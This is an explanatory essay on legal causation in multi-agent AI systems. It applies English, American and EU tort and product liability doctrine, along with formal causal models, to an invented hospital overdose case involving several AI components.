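# Legal causation and technical evidence of cause in multi-model and multi-agent AI systems

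## What must be proved when a system built from several models or agents does harm?

Legal causation is the connection that a claimant (the person who sues) must prove between a defendant's conduct and the harm. English, American and EU law all require it before a court awards compensation for an injury, though they divide the question differently. When a single machine is faulty, the claimant usually knows whom to sue and roughly what went wrong. This is harder to work out for a composite AI system, in which several models, agents (programs that use a model to plan and carry out steps), tools or data sources, often from different suppliers, together produce an output or action. The claimant must still show what a particular company did wrong and what difference that made.

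Courts have decided very few such cases. The fullest guidance in England so far is a July 2026 Legal Statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for technology. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, explains how existing private law applies to harm that nobody intended, but it does not bind judges. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind it, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the drafters saw no particular difficulty, in general, in applying the ordinary test of causation to AI. That is probably right for a chatbot with one developer, but less obviously so for the invented case that follows.

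### The dosing case

A hospital in England uses an AI system to set doses of a sedative. A nurse enters the request. An orchestrator, the program that divides the work among the other parts, calls a retrieval agent to fetch the current dosing table, then sends the table and the patient's weight to a dosing model. A specialist company made the dosing model by fine-tuning a general language model (training it further on examples of a narrow task). A checking agent from another supplier should block any order above 10 mg. A pump delivers the dose from a syringe that holds 50 mg.

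The patient weighs 50 kg, and the current table gives 100 micrograms per kilogram, so the right dose is 5 mg. The retrieval agent returns an outdated table that gives 1,000 micrograms per kilogram. The dosing model reads micrograms as milligrams. Either error alone would have emptied the syringe:

| Table | Units | Dose ordered | Dose delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Right | 5 mg | 5 mg |
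| Outdated | Right | 50 mg | 50 mg |
| Current | Wrong | 5,000 mg | 50 mg |
| Outdated (what happened) | Wrong (what happened) | 50,000 mg | 50 mg |

The checking agent receives the order and returns no alert. The nurse, whose screen shows no figure, starts the pump. The patient stops breathing and suffers a lasting brain injury, with a loss of £900,000.

The retrieval agent's supplier had known of the new table for three weeks and had not loaded it. The fine-tuner had trained the dosing model on 4,000 sample orders from a data supplier without checking them, and 200 of the orders had milligrams where micrograms belonged. Nobody yet knows why the checking agent failed. We assume that each of the three failures involved a breach by the company responsible for the component, meaning conduct that fell below what the law required.

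### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the main route to compensation where no contract links the parties. In American law a claimant must prove four things, which the Arizona Supreme Court has listed as a duty to meet a certain standard of care, a breach of that standard, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and actual damages. English judges use a longer list. In the UK Supreme Court's *Khan (Respondent) v Meadows (Appellant)* (2021), the lead judgment set out six questions:

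1. Can a claimant sue in negligence for this kind of harm?
2. Against which risks did the defendant have a duty to take care?
3. Did the defendant breach that duty?
4. Is the loss a consequence of the defendant's act or omission?
5. Is there a close enough link between the loss and the subject of the duty?
6. Does some other reason bar recovery, such as remoteness or a different effective cause?

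The fourth question in the six-step scheme is factual causation. Two of the seven judges wrote separately, and one of them, Lord Burrows, did not find the scheme helpful or necessary, so it is better to treat it as a guide than as a rule.

The defendant is a person or a company. An AI system has no legal personality in English law, and so, as Whittaker explains, nobody can be vicariously liable for its failures in the way an employer is liable for an employee's. The patient therefore has to allege that the retrieval agent's supplier left an old table in place for three weeks, and that this caused the injury.

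A party can breach a duty without causing the harm, and some engineers have started to design systems that allow for this. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes an audit system for groups of agents and machines that reports its findings under the four elements of American negligence law. It could report that a party breached a duty but that the breach made no difference to the outcome.

### Cause in fact and legal cause

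Lawyers in the English and American tradition usually divide causation into cause in fact and legal cause, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Cause in fact concerns what happened. Lawyers usually establish it with the but-for test, under which the defendant's wrongful conduct is a factual cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Legal cause, which American lawyers often call proximate cause, limits which factual causes lead to liability. It is less clearly defined, and scholars dispute whether it concerns causation at all or only policy. The American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law, keeps the but-for test but replaces the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability" (Steenson 2023).

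*Khan v Meadows* shows the difference between causing a loss in fact and being liable for it. A doctor negligently led Ms Meadows to believe that she did not carry the gene for haemophilia. Had she known the truth, she would have had the foetus tested and ended the pregnancy. Her son was born with haemophilia and, for unrelated reasons, autism. He would not have been born but for the doctor's mistake, so the mistake was a cause in fact of the costs of both conditions. The court awarded only the costs of the haemophilia, because the doctor's duty concerned only that risk.

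The patient in the dosing case should have little trouble proving legal cause against the companies closest to the dose, because an overdose is exactly the risk that a dosing table, a dosing model and a dose check exist to control. The case against the developer of the underlying language model is weaker. According to Whittaker, the Legal Statement says that such a developer is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. It also says that developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm from AI that acts autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable.

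Cause in fact is the difficult element in this case. The but-for test removes only the breach and keeps everything else the same, so the right comparison is a retrieval agent with the current table, not a hospital with no retrieval agent. With the current table, the unit error would still have led to the whole syringe being given. With the correct units, the old table would still have produced a dose of 50 mg. Each of these two suppliers can therefore truthfully say that its own breach made no difference. The supplier of the checking agent can't, because an alert would have stopped the order regardless of the earlier errors. Under a strict but-for test, only the failed safety check counts as a cause, even though the other two suppliers' errors produced the overdose. Few people would accept that result, and courts have other tests for harm with several causes.

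The common sense about causes that judges often rely on is not a safe guide here. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments that split an AI system into an agentic tool and a language model. People judged the agentic tool to be more of a cause. A judge who shared this intuition might be inclined to blame the retrieval agent more than the dosing model, but the facts don't support that, because either error was enough to cause the harm.

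### How sure the court must be

In English civil courts, a claimant must prove disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that each is more likely true than not. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child-protection case in what was then the UK's highest court, Lord Hoffmann described this as a binary system "in which the only values are 0 and 1". A court treats an event that is 51 per cent likely as having happened and one that is 49 per cent likely as not having happened, so a claimant who falls just short on a necessary fact loses. American courts generally apply the same threshold to civil claims and call it "preponderance of the evidence". The EU's product liability rules, described below, set out who must prove what but leave the standard of proof to national law.

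This matters for technical evidence because many of the methods produce scores. Suppose an analysis assigns 40 per cent to the fine-tuner. If that means a 40 per cent chance that the unit error played any part in the injury, the claim against the fine-tuner fails. If it means that the error certainly played a part and that 40 per cent is a fair measure of its share, causation may be proved and the figure bears on the amount of damages. An expert who presents such a figure has to explain which of the two it measures.

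### Product liability

A product liability claim concerns the condition of a product, and the claimant usually need not prove that anyone was careless. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may rightly expect or that the law requires. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and its 1985 predecessor still governs products from before then.

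If the hospital were in an EU country, several of the directive's provisions would fit the dosing case well. Software counts as a product, and a component can be intangible. When a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, a court assessing its safety must consider any failure to do so, and the checking agent closely fits that description. If the orchestrator's supplier assembled the whole system and sold it to the hospital, that company is liable as manufacturer for damage caused by any defective component it built in. The maker of a component is liable too, but only if the component made the whole product defective. A claimant suing the fine-tuner must therefore show that the dosing model made the system defective and that this defect caused the injury. In some cases, the directive lightens the claimant's burden through presumptions and duties to disclose evidence.

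*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes three types of product defect in US law: defects in design, in manufacture, and in warnings or instructions. The injured person can claim against anyone in the supply chain, usually without proving carelessness, although some courts treat design defects much as they treat negligence. Harm from a service normally leads to a negligence claim instead, and software has features of both products and services. English law is narrower. According to Whittaker's summary, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover pure software and applies only where the AI is part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this.

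The patient does not always have to name the faulty component. Hospitals owe their patients a duty of safe treatment that they cannot delegate. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that a hospital is likely to be liable when AI causes harm of the kind it had to guard against, even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used. Against the hospital, or against the assembler under the EU directive, the patient can treat the dosing system as a single unit and argue that it gave 50 mg instead of 5 and that the injury would not otherwise have happened. The harder question of which component was at fault then arises when whoever has paid tries to recover money from the suppliers. The patient faces that question if the hospital and the assembler cannot pay, or if the patient sues a supplier directly.

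### Who can see what

Seven kinds of party stand behind the dose. Contracts and hosting arrangements change the details, but their usual positions are roughly these:

| Party | Part in the dosing case | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Sold the 4,000 sample orders | Its own data and where they came from | What a model learned from them |
| Base-model developer | Trained the general language model | Its training data and the model's internals | The other agents and the ward |
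| Fine-tuner | Adapted that model to dosing | Its training examples and test results | The base model's training data |
| Agent suppliers | Supplied the retrieval and checking agents | Their own agent's code, inputs and outputs | What other components did with those outputs |
| Orchestrator's supplier | Assembled the system | Messages that pass through the orchestrator | The inner workings of each agent |
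| Deployer | The hospital | Its settings, the patient's record, the outcome | Most of what happened between request and dose |
| User | The nurse | The screen and the patient | Nearly everything else |

Struckman and Silbey (2025) describe AI development as fragmented supply chains in which many participants shape the final effects. The medical AI supply chain in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) runs from data collection through training and adaptation to clinical use, though the institute stresses that every system's chain is different. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) finds that each party can generally see and control only the parts it manages, and that typically no one can observe all of them. Even when open weights let anyone inspect a model, the software around it can stay closed.

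The paper's example is a workplace support chatbot. An employee writes of feeling overwhelmed, a database adds recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the result as a crisis, and a passing complaint becomes a formal report. It is hard to identify one faulty part in this system. The dosing case is easier for the claimant because three identifiable things went wrong.

The example is also easier for the claimant because the set of agents is fixed. In newer systems, a coordinating agent may choose other companies' agents while the task is running. Srinivasan, writing about American law, points out that the deployer may not know which agents took part. Srinivasan argues that without a record of the instructions and data passed at each handoff, a claimant would find it nearly impossible to show which agent caused the harm. The patient has to prove the case but starts with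 less information than anyone in the table.

### Three kinds of technical evidence

Engineers have methods that might fill some of these gaps, each aimed at a different link in the chain.

- **Logs with counterfactual replay.** A trace is the ordered record of one run of a system, with its messages, tool calls and outputs, and in a counterfactual replay investigators run the incident again with one element changed, such as the current table in place of the old one. This addresses the links between components, and from their outputs to the dose.
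- **Training data attribution.** These methods estimate how a model's output would change if its developer had removed or altered given training examples. They address the link from the data supplier and the fine-tuner to the dosing model, where the issue is whether the 200 faulty orders produced the unit error.
- **Causal tracing.** Researchers change a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, to find which of its parts produced the result. This addresses the link inside the dosing model, between the table it received and the dose it wrote.

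Whether each kind of evidence can satisfy a legal test, and which one, depends first on what courts require when correcting one breach would not have changed the outcome. This was the case with the old table and the unit error, where the patient would still have received the same 50 mg.

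## How do courts treat harm that has several causes?

English and American courts start with the but-for test however many causes a harm has, and it usually works. More than one breach can pass the test. If a crash would not have happened without one driver's speeding and another's failure to look, both are but-for causes. The test causes difficulty when the harm would still have happened if any one of the breaches had been absent, as with the old table and the unit error. Courts have made several exceptions for such cases, but most come from litigation over fires and industrial disease, so working out which would fit a hospital's software takes some care.

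### The but-for test

The standard English illustration, *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1969), is also a hospital case. Three night watchmen came to a casualty department vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not see them and told the nurse to send them home. One died of arsenic poisoning that day. The High Court held that the doctor should have examined the man, but it rejected his widow's claim because it found that the staff could not have diagnosed the poisoning and given an antidote in time.

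In the dosing case, only the breach by the supplier of the checking agent satisfies the test, and even that depends on what the breach was. Suppose the check failed because a server had crashed, and the supplier's breach was that nobody was monitoring it. If a careful supplier would have needed ten minutes to restart the server, and the nurse started the pump after two, the patient would have suffered the same injury. The supplier would then escape liability, as the hospital did in *Barnett*.

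According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks the test is difficult to apply where nobody kept the evidence, or where the system's autonomy makes it impossible to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened. The Taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or guardrails. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) adds that the Taskforce considers the problem no more severe than in cases without AI.

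That may be true when evidence is missing, but in the dosing case the simulations would work perfectly. They would confirm that correcting either upstream supplier's error alone leaves the dose at 50 mg. More evidence would only strengthen the two suppliers' defence, so the patient needs a different rule to hold the suppliers liable.

### Causes that were each enough

American courts have dealt with harm from several causes in fire cases. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld an instruction that let the jury hold the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. A strict but-for test would have excused the railway if the other fire would have done the same damage by itself.

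Under a separate rule in the Third Restatement of Torts, if several acts occur and each would have been a but-for cause without the others, each counts as a factual cause. Ferey and Dehez (2016) explain that the rule exists because letting the wrongdoers go free would offend common sense and justice. They also list related concepts in the Restatement, including "multiple sufficient causal sets" and "trivial contribution". A causal set is a group of conditions that are sufficient together. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, three people lean on a car parked at the edge of a drop, and the weight of any two would have pushed it over. No one's weight was necessary or sufficient alone, but each person belongs to a pair whose weight was sufficient, so all three are causes. A contribution that is trivial compared with the rest does not lead to liability.

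The idea behind these rules is close to the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in 1985 from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Judges seldom apply the test by name, but it explains why both upstream errors count as causes.

Take the old table, a patient of 50 kg, a model that multiplies the table's figure by the weight, a silent check and a nurse who starts the pump. Together these guarantee a dose of 50 mg, whichever way the model reads the units. Remove the old table and the rest no longer guarantee an overdose, so the old table is a cause. The same reasoning works for the unit error, which empties the syringe with either table. The silent check belongs to both sets. The test therefore catches all three suppliers. (Turning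 it into a calculation requires more exact definitions, which come later.)

The old table did not preempt the unit error, although the fine-tuner might reply that the table had already fixed a harmful dose before the dosing model misread anything. Preemption occurs when one cause produces the harm before another, also sufficient, can take effect. In Anglo-American law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only the person behind the first cause is then liable. Here the table and the unit error took effect together, in the same multiplication, and the order for 50,000 mg reflects both. The fine-tuner's argument would succeed if the pump had emptied the syringe on an earlier order and the unit error had first appeared in a second order, when there was nothing left to deliver.

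Defendants have a better defence when their wrong was an omission. According to the encyclopedia, Anglo-American courts always impose liability where two wrongful acts were each sufficient for the harm, but usually do not where the two wrongs were omissions. The textbook example is a hire car with bad brakes whose driver never presses the brake pedal. The hire company should have repaired the brakes and the driver should have used them, but neither step alone would have stopped the car.

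The dosing case looks very similar to this if we describe the breaches as omissions. The retrieval agent's supplier failed to load the new table, and the fine-tuner failed to check the sample orders. Preventing the overdose required both the current table and the right units. The patient's lawyers would do better to plead that one company's agent sent a wrong table and that the other company trained and sold a model that misread units, because these are acts. Both descriptions are accurate, and it is uncomfortable that so much money might depend on the choice between them. Software makes the choice harder than usual because almost any defect is both something that someone supplied and something that someone failed to fix.

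There is less English authority on harm with several causes, each sufficient on its own. In *Kuwait Airways Corporation v Iraqi Airways Company* (2002), Lord Nicholls gave the example of two people who independently look for a gas leak with lighted candles. Under the simple but-for test, neither would be responsible, but Lord Nicholls thought a court could still hold both responsible. The UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others* (2021) gives a similar example, in which two hunters shoot a hiker at the same moment and either bullet would have been fatal. Neither case was a negligence claim on such facts, so the two upstream suppliers could contest liability, though an English judge would probably hold both liable.

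### Material contribution to damage

Material contribution to damage is mainly an English rule, although it comes from a Scottish appeal. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker developed pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, from breathing silica dust. Some of the dust came from a pneumatic hammer, and the employer could not have prevented it. The rest came from swing grinders, where the employer had let the dust extractor clog up (facts as recounted by Master Davison in the High Court's *Shaikh Abdul Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State*, 2026). The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust from the grinders was more than negligible and, in Lord Reid's words, "did help to produce the disease". The worker did not have to prove that he would have stayed healthy if he had breathed only the hammer's dust.

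Pneumoconiosis gets worse with more dust, so a court can in principle work out each source's share. (The employer in *Bonnington* never asked for that and paid for the whole disease.) Later courts extended the rule to injuries that nobody can divide:

- In *Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008), poor hospital care and pancreatitis, for which nobody was to blame, both weakened a patient who then had a cardiac arrest. Medical science could not show what would have happened with proper care. The Court of Appeal in England accepted that a more than negligible contribution to the weakness was enough.
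- In *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), a hospital was slow to treat a patient with appendicitis, who developed sepsis. The Privy Council, which hears appeals from Bermuda, held that it did not matter whether the contributing factors operated at the same time or one after another.
- In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings Ltd* (2023), a worker who had breathed the solvent TCE developed Parkinson's disease. The English Court of Appeal confirmed that a wrongdoer who materially contributes to an indivisible injury is liable for all of it. The worker still lost, because the evidence showed only that TCE was a risk factor for Parkinson's disease and not that it had contributed to this worker's illness.

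Under *Williams*, it makes no difference in the dosing case that the table went wrong before the dosing model did. Under *Holmes*, proof that mislabelled training examples tend to produce unit errors establishes only a risk factor. To succeed against the data supplier, the patient must also show that the 200 faulty orders contributed to this model's error on this order.

#### Many small contributions

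The judgment in *Arch* includes an example that resembles a large group of agents more closely than any dust case does. Twenty people push a bus over a cliff when about thirteen would have been enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient, yet the judges thought it right to call each one a cause. *The law of causation* notes that the example comes from an article by the legal scholar Jane Stapleton.

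A dosing system could fail in the same way. Suppose that twenty agents, each from a different supplier, adjust a correct dose of 5 mg, and each carelessly adds 1 mg, so that the patient receives 25 mg. If doses of 18 mg or more cause the injury, any thirteen of the additions would have been enough. Without any one agent's addition, the patient would still have received 24 mg and been injured, and that addition alone would have produced a harmless dose of 6 mg. Under the but-for test, no supplier caused the injury, but under the material contribution test all twenty did, if each addition counts as more than negligible.

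In *Arch*, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK, brought a test case on whether business interruption insurance covered losses from the Covid-19 pandemic. The court had to decide what the policies meant, so a judge in a negligence case could treat its remarks on causation as helpful without having to follow them.

The Taskforce's Legal Statement applies the principle to AI. In Mishcon de Reya's account of the Statement, the principle covers cases where several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. A claimant may then succeed by proving that a party materially contributed to the damage. The Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why courts could not use this approach for AI harms, and relies on a recent Supreme Court decision that endorsed the principle as a general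 one. That decision may be *Arch*, because the Statement's formulation closely resembles the bus example, but neither Mishcon de Reya nor Mills & Reeve names it.

*New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one using only human staff and the other an AI system. Both carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together the discharges push the pollution above a threshold. The example makes the sensible point that an AI contribution counts in the same way as a human one, but those facts alone don't require the exception. If the threshold is 100 units and each plant adds 60, removing either discharge would keep the river below the threshold, so each plant is an ordinary but-for cause. The exception starts to matter with a third such plant, when any two discharges would be enough.

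#### The two upstream suppliers

The old table and the unit error do not fit the Taskforce's formulation exactly, because each was sufficient by itself. It would be strange if this helped the suppliers, since a person whose push would have moved the bus alone surely has no better excuse than one of the twenty. But the dosing errors differ from the dust in *Bonnington* in a way that a defendant could exploit. Each source of dust put its own particles into the worker's lungs, whereas the two dosing errors multiplied a number, and neither supplied an identifiable part of the 50 mg.

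Another objection is that medical science could not answer the but-for question in *Bailey*, whereas in the dosing case the answer is known and favours the suppliers. Some of the reasoning in *Holmes* helps the patient here. The trial judge asked whether the exposure contributed "regardless of whether, but for the tort, the injury would have occurred", and the Court of Appeal held that this was the correct test.

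The Court of Appeal's decision in *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025), on a claim about psychiatric care and a patient's suicide, weighs against that. LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025) reads the decision as a check on lawyers who invoke material contribution in place of but-for causation without asking whether it suits the facts. The but-for test remains the primary rule, and the exception is narrow. St John's Chambers' *Material contribution* (2025) likewise finds that the doctrine, which comes from industrial disease cases, still causes difficulty in clinical negligence. A claimant who cannot satisfy the but-for test therefore needs a reason for departing from it. The patient in the dosing case has a good reason, because two wrongdoers would otherwise each escape liability by blaming the other. The patient's argument would be weaker if the second cause were nobody's fault.

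#### Do cascading failures have a cause?

Some researchers in multi-agent security claim that cascading failures, in which an error spreads and grows as it passes from agent to agent, have no proximate cause. If they mean that no single agent's error explains the outcome, they are often right, but the law does not require a single cause. In the bus example, all twenty people caused the fall. In ordinary cases where several wrongful acts were all necessary for the harm, American and English courts regularly hold each wrongdoer liable for all of it.

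The researchers have identified a real gap, but it lies mostly in breach and foreseeability. A claimant can rely on material contribution only against someone who breached a duty, and in a cascade every agent may have behaved as a careful designer would expect. The workplace chatbot that Neumann and Singh describe, which turned a passing complaint into a formal report, may be such a case. A court may also refuse to impose liability where nobody could have foreseen how the harm came about. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce acknowledges that multi-agent systems can behave unpredictably and that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it hard to hold AI providers liable unless tort law develops. The suppliers in the dosing case can't rely on either argument, because the errors are identifiable and an overdose was the obvious danger.

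### Material increase in risk

Every test so far requires proof that the defendant's conduct contributed to the injury. Under one narrow exception in English law, the claimant need only show that the defendant materially increased the risk of the injury.

*McGhee v National Coal Board* (1973), another Scottish appeal, concerned a brick kiln worker who developed dermatitis from brick dust. The employer was not at fault for the dust but should have provided showers. Without them, the worker went home with dust still on his skin. Nobody could say whether washing at work would have prevented the disease, but the House of Lords held the employer liable. Lord Reid saw no substantial difference between increasing the risk of an injury and contributing to it. Later judges disagreed on that point and now treat *McGhee* as an early example of the separate exception that the House of Lords recognised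 almost thirty years later.

#### Fairchild and the cases that followed

The leading case, the House of Lords' *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002), has narrow facts. It decided three appeals about mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, where the victims had breathed asbestos dust in more than one employment. A single fibre or many fibres might equally well have triggered the disease, so the victims could not show which employment had caused it. Mondaq's *Personal Injury Liability Reviewed* (2002) reproduces the start of Lord Bingham's summary of the problem, in which a worker is employed at different times by two employers who both have a duty to prevent the worker from inhaling the dust, and both breach it. The court can discount any source other than asbestos at work, but there is no scientific way to tell whose dust was responsible. The House of Lords allowed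 the claims because each breach had materially increased the risk.

Two later decisions tested how far this goes. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), one of the exposures had occurred while the victim was self-employed. The House of Lords held that the exception still applied, since it did not matter whether the other exposure was wrongful, natural or the victim's own doing. (It also held that each defendant should pay only for its share of the risk, which Parliament promptly reversed for mesothelioma.)

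In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), one employer had exposed the victim to asbestos, and the only other source was the low level in the general environment. The employer's dust had raised the victim's risk by 18 per cent. By a simple calculation, the chance that this dust was responsible was about 18 in 118, or 15 per cent, far below the more than 50 per cent needed for proof on the balance of probabilities. The Supreme Court held the employer liable in full and refused to require proof that its dust had doubled the risk.

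An increase in risk can be too small to count as material, though nobody has set a precise threshold. Geldards' *New Court of Appeal ruling on material increase in mesothelioma claims* describes a 2023 High Court decision that an increase of no more than 0.1 per cent was too small.

Lord Rodger set out the conditions for the exception in *Fairchild*. The most important here is that current science must make it inherently impossible to prove the exact cause. The defendant must also have put this particular claimant at risk, and the injury must have come from the kind of risk the defendant created. The exception does not apply where quite different things could have caused the injury. Lord Rodger's example was *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), in which a premature baby lost its sight after receiving too much oxygen but also had several conditions that can cause blindness.

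#### Rehman, and what a perfect record would show

*Rehman* is the clearest recent guide to the first condition. It concerned 23 claims about people who died of Covid-19 in care homes during the first wave of the pandemic. The claimants said that government policies of March and April 2020 had allowed new residents without symptoms to mix with others when the new residents should have isolated for 14 days. The claimants accepted that they could not prove the source of any of the infections. Master Davison ended these parts of the claims before trial.

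The material contribution argument failed because the claimants could show at most that the breaches had put more virus into the air, not that any of that virus had infected the person who died. Increasing the risk of an injury did not count as contributing to it. The argument based on *Fairchild* failed because proving infection was difficult but not inherently impossible. Other claimants had brought arguable cases on ordinary principles, including food-factory workers who relied on a sudden surge of infections and the absence of other likely sources.

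The judgment uses the example of closed-circuit television to illustrate the difference. Even if cameras had recorded the whole working life of a person with mesothelioma, and scientists had monitored the air throughout, no one could say which fibres caused the cancer. A similar record in a care home could have helped a great deal, so the Covid claimants' difficulty was "lack of evidence".

In the same thought experiment applied to the dosing system, a perfect recording of every message, model version, setting and random choice would show which table the retrieval agent sent, how the dosing model read the units and what the checking agent did with the order. If the companies kept no such recording, the patient has lost evidence that could have existed, and on the reasoning in *Rehman* the *Fairchild* exception is not available. In most disputes about which component failed, the possibility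 of better logging would count against the claimant, even if only the defendants could have installed it.

This seems harsh, but the claimant still has some help. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce suggests that a court could draw inferences, or treat the claimant's evidence more favourably, where the defendant's failure to keep records added to the uncertainty. That is a more suitable remedy for poor logging than *Fairchild* because it affects only the party who failed to keep records, while *Fairchild* could make both that party and one who kept good logs liable.

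The exception might still apply where even a complete record would not show what caused the harm. One possible example is the link between training data and a model's behaviour. The data supplier's 200 faulty orders, 5 per cent of the sample, may well have raised the risk of a unit error, but a full record of the dosing run would not show whether they produced it. The patient would still face two problems. First, a developer can in principle retrain the model without those orders and see what changes, so proof may be possible, though expensive. Second, the unit error might instead have come from the base model or the wording of the instructions, which would make the case look more like *Wilsher* than *Fairchild*.

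According to Mills & Reeve, the Taskforce is more open to the exception and thinks courts could apply either *Fairchild* or material contribution to AI harm where the but-for test is not practical. But A&O Shearman notes that courts have not used *Fairchild* outside personal injury, although some lawyers argue that they should. *Rehman* was a first-instance decision in which the claimants' lawyers had conceded a great deal, and a higher court could take a broader view of impossibility. For now, a claimant who relies on the exception should expect the defendant to ask what proper logs would have shown.

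The exception does not help with the three failures in the dosing case. All three suppliers raised the risk of an overdose, but the table, the unit error and the silent check are known facts, so there is no scientific uncertainty for the exception to resolve.

### Superseding causes and autonomous AI

A defendant who is proven to have caused harm may still not be liable if courts attribute the harm to a later event instead. American lawyers call such an event a superseding cause, and English lawyers say that an intervening act has broken the chain of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later human act usually has this effect in Anglo-American law only if the person acts voluntarily and independently of the defendant, is responsible for their own actions, and is highly culpable, which generally means acting intentionally or recklessly. Carelessness is not normally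 enough. An abnormally large natural event or an extraordinary coincidence can also relieve the defendant of liability.

These rules would give the companies in the dosing case little help. The nurse started the pump without seeing a figure and did nothing reckless. A careless failure to catch a mistake rarely excuses whoever made it, so the upstream suppliers would probably fail if they argued that the checking agent's silence superseded their errors. The combination of events was not extraordinary either, because the injury needed only one upstream error and a failed check, and hospitals install checks because dosing errors happen. The answer would probably differ if someone had broken into the system and deliberately replaced the table.

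On deliberate misuse, the Taskforce compares AI developers with knife makers. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that a knife maker presumably knows criminals may misuse its knives, but a criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. Similarly, a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's qualification that the more general the AI's purpose, "the more extreme the circumstances would have to be".

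An autonomous act by the AI is harder to classify. Freshfields reports that the Taskforce recognises such acts as closer in substance to human decisions, which might suggest that they too break the chain of causation. But unlike a criminal, an AI system cannot be sued, so the victim might be left with nobody to hold responsible. Partly for this reason, the Taskforce thinks developers and deployers will usually be liable for autonomous acts of a foreseeable kind. Much depends on what the system could do and how closely someone supervised it, or should have. The dosing model's unit error would easily count as foreseeable, because confusing milligrams with micrograms is a well-known mistake in medicine.

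California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to claims that AI caused harm. A defendant that developed, modified or used the AI may not plead as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not make anyone liable automatically, and defendants can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company could therefore still use many of the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system did.

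If the hospital were in California, AB 316 would bar the fine-tuner from using the defense that the dosing model made the unit error on its own. It would not bar the fine-tuner from arguing that the old table alone would have emptied the syringe. The patient would have to answer that argument with California's "substantial factor" test, which allows for independent causes that were each enough to produce the harm.

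## How can the legal question be turned into a calculation?

A judge can apply the NESS test to three suppliers by reasoning in words. An investigator with thousands of agent messages needs a definition of cause exact enough for a computer to apply, and an expert witness needs one they can defend under cross-examination. Most attempts at such a definition start from a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each variable that depends on others.

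The dosing case needs four variables:

- T is 1 if the retrieval agent sends the old table and 0 if it sends the current one.
- U is 1 if the dosing model misreads the units and 0 if it reads them correctly.
- C is 1 if the checking agent stays silent and 0 if it raises an alert.
- H is 1 if the patient is injured and 0 if not.

The equation for the injury is H = C × max(T, U), which means that the patient is injured if the checker stays silent and at least one of the other two errors occurs. The patient's weight, the syringe and the nurse are fixed background conditions. In the actual events, T, U and C were all 1, so H was 1.

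The equations also give the result of an intervention, in which the investigator sets a variable by hand and solves for the rest again. The but-for test is an intervention on a single variable. Setting T to 0 gives H = 1 × max(0, 1) = 1, so the injury still happens, and setting U to 0 gives the same result. Setting C to 0 gives H = 0, so only the checker's silence passes the test.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

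The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a broader definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. It defines an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event as opposed to a general tendency such as smoking causing cancer. Under the modified version, a set of facts is an actual cause of the harm if it meets three conditions:

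1. The facts and the harm both occurred.
2. Changing the facts prevents the harm, while the investigator holds some other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The checker's silence meets all three conditions with nothing held fixed. The old table alone doesn't meet the second condition, because the unit error remains whatever we hold fixed. Changing both the table and the units prevents the injury, but changing only one doesn't. The pair is therefore a cause, and each error is what Halpern calls "part of a cause". Halpern reaches the same result for a forest fire where lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start it, and suggests that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in the definition.

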